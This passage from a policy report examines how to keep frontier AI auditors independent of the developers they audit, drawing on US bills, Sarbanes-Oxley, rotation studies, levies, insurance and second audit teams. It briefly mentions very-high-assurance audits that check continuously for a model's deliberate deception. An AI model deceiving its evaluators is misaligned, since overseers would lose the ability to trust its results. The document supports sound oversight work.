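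One of the grounds for revocation is well designed because it gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is close to the "vigilant" incentives in Bova's model, which penalise auditors for missing problems.

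Officials may still hesitate to revoke a licence. If only two or three IVOs are licensed, losing one could leave a developer without a verifier or give the remaining IVOs more work than they can handle. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring Congress's audit office to report annually on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. It does not limit how often a developer can change its IVO or require the developer to explain the change, though the Under Secretary could add such rules.

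### Government evaluators and the next Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would use government evaluators instead of private verifiers. They would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three federal proposals under discussion in early December. The other two, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, both rely on IVOs. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract. However, most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and the government would have to compete with developers to hire evaluators.

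Federal law could also override state rules on auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers related to outside audits of catastrophic risk, which could have blocked Illinois's requirement. California's law would probably have been less likely to be blocked, since it imposes no obligations on developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

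Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they may find some Republican support for AI rules, but that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry and has encouraged it to police itself.

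## Which arrangements would make auditors more independent?

The American laws and bills of 2026 mostly let AI developers choose their auditors, then try to protect the auditors' independence through licences and bans on financial ties. American accounting has relied on similar safeguards since 2002. More ambitious remedies would take away the company's power to choose the auditor, to pay it, or to control access and publication. Removing one of these powers leaves the others in place, so an auditor with public funding, for example, can still examine only what the developer shows it.

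### American accounting after Enron

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors makes the choice instead of the managers who prepared the accounts. Auditors may not sell their clients bookkeeping, financial information systems and several other services, although they can give tax advice if the committee approves. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or chief financial officer, their old firm generally cannot audit the company for the next year.

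The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit supervised by the SEC. Before 2002 the profession largely regulated itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. The board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years. Listed companies provide most of its funding through a compulsory fee, which they cannot withhold when an inspection goes badly.

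Inspections seem to have improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that refused to admit the board's inspectors. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the audited figures more. Neither study could measure how many errors auditors missed, so this evidence is less direct than the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

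Inspections can also be corrupted when the firm being inspected can offer the inspectors jobs. KPMG hired former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects its audits, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then revised paperwork from some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

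### Limits on consulting, shares and jobs

Banning auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit removes income that a developer could use to reward them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting and to avoid getting a large share of their revenue from any one client. Other professions often cap that share at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent. Since there are fewer than ten serious frontier developers, it would have to audit nearly all of them or find other clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

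Brundage and colleagues would also forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Many qualified people hold such shares, and an auditor could still hire them as subcontractors for a narrow technical task. But a subcontractor with a conflict of interest might then do the real work while the lead auditor is in charge only in name. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial audit.

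Waiting periods between jobs at auditors and developers make it harder for an auditor to win a job at a developer by writing a lenient report. But the auditor can still hope for a job once the period ends, and a long wait may discourage people from becoming auditors.

Brundage and colleagues tie these rules to their four levels of assurance. They describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

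| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months; mostly accepts the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| 2: Moderate | Spends months checking documents and repeating a sample of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Waiting periods, varied sources of revenue, disclosed contract terms |
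| 3: High | Works with the company for years and can examine any area of concern | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the company pays; an oversight body sees the full report and can inspect the audit |
| 4: Very high | Checks continuously for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams; government probably takes part |

The strictest rules apply to audits that nobody can yet perform. The rules are lighter at the first level, which was the highest reached in practice when Brundage and his co-authors published their paper in January 2026. Lighter rules make it easier to start auditing, but readers may doubt the results because auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and may also depend on its money. Brundage and his co-authors called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026,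 but did not recommend a particular one because so little evidence exists.

### Fixed terms and rotation

Rotation limits a developer's power to reward an auditor with further work, though the developer keeps some of that power while the auditor can still be reappointed. For decades, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms. Companies appointed a firm for three years and could reappoint it twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounting in the final three-year term, when they could no longer win reappointment. This fits the earlier model of an auditor's incentives, since an auditor about to leave has little to lose from a critical report.

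Changing firms also has drawbacks. In another study of Italy, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors worked about 17 per cent more hours than usual in their first year, but the quality of the audited figures was lower in the first three years than later. A new auditor knows less about the client and also wants to be reappointed. Either could lower quality, and the study cannot fully separate their effects.

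The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit firms to rotate the partners who lead an audit, but it doesn't require companies to change audit firms. Congress asked its audit office to study whether to require that too. In 2003, nearly all the largest accounting firms told the office that a change of firm would raise first-year audit costs by more than 20 per cent. The firms had an interest in giving a high estimate, because they would have lost long-standing clients under mandatory rotation.

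*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotation to protect against familiarity and capture when evaluators return to the same developer. But a new evaluator may need weeks to understand the developer's internal tools, and by then the model may have changed. If only three organisations can do the work, each can also expect another turn in a few years. Replacing only the team leader preserves more knowledge, but the organisation still wants to keep the client. A single fixed term that the developer can neither end early nor renew would address that problem better than renewable terms.

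### Who should assign the auditor?

Random assignment prevents a developer from picking the mildest auditor. Suppose four auditors have strictness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that knows these scores and can choose freely will pick the one at 0.2, while a random draw gives an average of 0.5. If the developer may reject one auditor before the draw, it will reject the strictest, and the average falls to 0.4, or to 0.3 if it may reject two. A scheme should therefore allow objections only for specific reasons, such as a conflict of interest or a poor security record, and someone other than the developer should decide whether they are valid.

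The trial in Gujarat supports assigning auditors as part of a package that also changed their pay and checked their readings. It does not show how well assignment works alone, or in a field with very few auditors. If only one organisation can properly test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, there is no pool of auditors to assign from.

A regulator could appoint auditors and match them to tasks by skill. Stein and colleagues consider such auditors potentially very independent, because getting more work depends on satisfying the public body rather than the company. But they warn that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting, and that public tendering is slow. An official who wants to avoid disputes might also keep choosing auditors who cause little trouble. Choosing auditors at random from a list of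 organisations qualified for each type of test would reduce that risk and take less time than a new tender for every model.

### A levy to pay for audits

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them, and give them a protected way to report interference.

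A levy on revenue could raise similar amounts. In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, and recurring revenue is an estimate based on current sales, not a year's actual income. If the figure is right, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise:

0.001 × $70 billion = $70 million a year

METR raised about as much, $71 million in commitments, over six months of 2026. At the costs in the table, $70 million would pay for about 70 audits at the second level, or 14 continuous ones at $5 million each. Frontier developers are too few to need that many audits, and there are probably too few auditors to carry them out. A small levy could therefore pay for a much larger profession, but training the auditors would take years.

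The choice of what to tax also matters. A revenue levy might collect little or nothing from Safe Superintelligence, which is developing advanced AI without making products a priority. A levy on capital spending would collect money from such companies earlier, although a developer that rents its computers could report less capital spending than a rival that buys them. A levy on total computing spending might be fairer, but an outsider would have to verify the amount.

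Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, provide the initial funding. This would be quick, but the companies could leave. If one company supplied half of a voluntary fund, its threat to withdraw could put as much pressure on the fund's managers as a client puts on an auditor. The forum also says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate", but a fund that protects independence must be able to send auditors to developers that do not want them. The compulsory fee that supports the PCAOB is a better model in this respect, although it pays for supervision, not the audits themselves.

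A levy would also spare taxpayers the cost, which Kalkar and colleagues list among the aims of a funding scheme for verifiers. Auditors would still depend on the fund's managers and want to please them, so the fund should make public how it chooses auditors and when it drops one.

### A second team to repeat the work

Repeating audits makes a false report more likely to be exposed. In the earlier example of an auditor's incentives, the penalty for a false report had to exceed $90 million to deter it, because the chance of exposure was only 5 per cent. If a second team repeats half of all audits and detects 80 per cent of the false reports among them, the repeats alone expose 40 per cent of all false reports. The necessary penalty then falls to about $11 million. Repeating half of all audits is realistic in frontier AI because there are so few developers, whereas a regulator of thousands of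 factories could not afford it.

A second audit team needs the same access and the same version of the model as the first. Its errors must also be unrelated to the first team's. If each team has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If both miss it because they use the same flawed test, the chance that neither finds it remains 20 per cent. Evaluators who share methods, donors and former employers will often overlook the same things.

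Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the PCAOB to organise such checks. It would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than the civil service does and withdraw auditors' accreditation. Government would approve its standards. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could help appoint them. The KPMG affair is a reason to limit job moves between this body and the auditors it inspects, too.

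A professional association could do some of this without a new law. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of members, peer review, complaints procedures and published disciplinary decisions. It also suggests compulsory insurance against professional mistakes once such policies are widely available. Expulsion from the association would hurt an auditor only if clients cared about membership. Peer review does not guarantee good audits either, since American accounting had it long before Enron collapsed.

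### Rights to see and to publish

AEF-1 deals with the terms of an evaluation rather than who pays for it. It requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on results. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of AEF-1, evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model, enough computing power and time to explore unexpected results, and control over their methods and how they present the results.

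Government bodies have begun to make similar recommendations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that every evaluation state its purpose, method, model settings, limitations and potential conflicts. Readers can then at least give a result less weight if, for example, the evaluator had four days and no access to the final safeguards.

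Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and sometimes makes the resulting bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not correct enough for the exaggeration. The effect may be weaker among AI evaluators, who are professionals with reputations at stake, but disclosing a conflict should not count as resolving it.

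If auditors have a right to evidence, a company that refuses to provide it has to face consequences. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, which is serious for a company that needs audited accounts. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a developer withholds information without a good reason. This would work only if the developer needed the auditor's approval for something, such as a licence, a government contract or insurance.

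Auditors' independence also depends on who controls the evidence after the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that developers can undermine evaluators by controlling their notes, and mentions escrow, in which a neutral party holds sensitive notes. A regulator or court could then compare the notes with the published report. Anthropic's terms with METR let METR say whether it agrees with redactions, so readers can be warned about a disputed redaction, but no one outside the company can overrule it. An arbitrator with the power to overrule redactions could review the full text without revealing trade secrets to the public.

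### Which tests should the government run?

A public testing body does not need fees from developers, and a law can require them to give it access. Stein and colleagues would have a public body handle the tests most critical to safety, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings or to secret information. Under public supervision, private auditors could review a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary use of the model.

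This division gives the state the audits in which a lenient report could do the most harm and would be hardest for outsiders to check. It also needs a lot of staff. The paper estimates that American public bodies employ about 1,800 people for aviation audits and 1,200 for medical devices. Scaling those figures to an American generative AI industry of $25 billion in 2024 gives 600–900 people based on aviation and 100–200 based on medical devices, so Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds. They acknowledge that the method is crude. OpenAI's reported revenue alone is now nearly three times the industry figure they used, but the number of models that need testing has not necessarily tripled.

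Britain's AISI shows that a government can build at least part of this capacity. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. The United States has been slower, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the government's standards institute, has started to evaluate models with blind data. Developers do not see the questions beforehand, so they cannot train a model to pass that test.

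Governments have interests of their own. They buy AI, compete with other countries to lead in it, and listen to companies that employ voters. A minister who has promised growth from AI may resist a finding that delays a model, and a government that wants to punish a developer may accept such a finding too readily. Legislators can also defund or abolish an oversight body. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped the provision.

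Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. A fee fixed in law gives testers some protection from annual budget fights, and fixed terms would make it harder to dismiss their leaders after an unwelcome report. But more protection from politicians leaves voters less able to do anything about testers who perform badly. This is easier to accept if the testers measure risk and an elected body decides how much to allow.

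### Can insurers do better than auditors?

The essay in AI Frontiers that criticises developers for hiring their own referees proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer could lose its own money if a developer turned out to be more dangerous than it appeared, so it would want an accurate assessment and would either carry one out or pay an auditor to do so.

Suppose a developer needs a $1 billion policy and has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount. The insurer will pay an average of $30 million a year in claims. If it believes a flattering report that puts the chance at 1 per cent, it will charge about $10 million plus its costs, and lose an average of $20 million a year. An auditor hired by the developer has no comparable reason to catch the error.

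A blog post by the Institute for Law & AI adds that an insurer covering many companies gains from safety research that helps all of them, while each company alone has little reason to fund it. The post also argues that the threat of lawsuits is not enough to make developers careful, because they are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars.

However, insurers may not be able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. These objections apply most clearly to the many businesses that use AI. A law could require the few frontier developers to open their records to an insurer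 as a condition of cover, although the insurer would still need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

Insurers also learn slowly about the risk of rare disasters. With a 3 per cent yearly risk, there is a 74 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a claim (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). An insurer that had wrongly assumed 1 per cent would probably win customers with its low prices during that decade, and its managers would collect bonuses for it. Since developers would presumably choose their insurer, competition among insurers could weaken scrutiny, as it did among credit rating agencies.

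An insurer that sells a $1 billion policy pays the same whether a disaster does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. It also pays only for harm that victims successfully claim for. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for an AI insurer, think insurers could be natural employers of auditors. But they expect insurance to suit the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

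Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money to cover losses from an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds in which a developer pays investors regular interest while their money sits in safe assets as collateral, which would cover losses after a defined catastrophe. Regulators could require developers to have such bonds. Investors would then want to know how likely a catastrophe was. Someone would have to define the catastrophe in advance and decide whether it had happened, and the developer should do neither.

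### Scarce people, secrets and deadlines

Nearly all these remedies depend on the same small group of people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred full-time staff to test frontier AI for safety. Strict rules on shares and former jobs would exclude many of them, while second teams and rotation would require more people. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who have many of the skills and fewer ties to developers. Until there are more auditors, it makes sense to apply the strictest rules to the people who lead audits and write conclusions, and looser ones to specialists who answer a narrow question.

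An independent audit can also take more time than a developer wants to give. Assigning an auditor after a model is finished could delay its release by weeks, and the company would blame the auditor for the delay. A standing audit team could start during training and have most of its questions ready before training ends. But the longer the team stays, the more familiar it becomes with the people it is judging, so a different team might review its conclusions before release.

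Each additional auditor could leak a secret, and one who moves between rival developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. In takeovers, companies partly solve this problem with "clean teams", who see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could use it. AI auditors could work under similar rules, on monitored computers at the developer's office. These rules protect the developer's secrets, but a developer that writes them alone can also use them to hide problems.

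Fathom wants a growing market of verifiers but accepts that competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risks. For those risks, a few well-funded auditors who are assigned their work may be safer than a crowded market in which developers choose their auditors. This arrangement would reduce the variety of auditing methods, though public research grants could partly make up for that.

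### Questions to ask about an audit

No published label yet shows how independent an AI audit was, but the report, the contract and the auditor's funding policy can answer much of the following:

- Who chose the auditor, and could the developer have rejected it?
- Who pays, and what else do the auditor or its staff get from the developer, such as consulting work, shares or free use of models?
- Who decides whether the auditor comes back next time?
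- Who set the scope, and which serious risks fall outside it?
- What did the auditor ask to see but not receive, and how long did it have?
- Who could delay, redact or block the report, and did any outside authority get the full version?
- Has a separate team repeated any of the work?
- Who decided how much risk was acceptable, and can the public challenge that decision?
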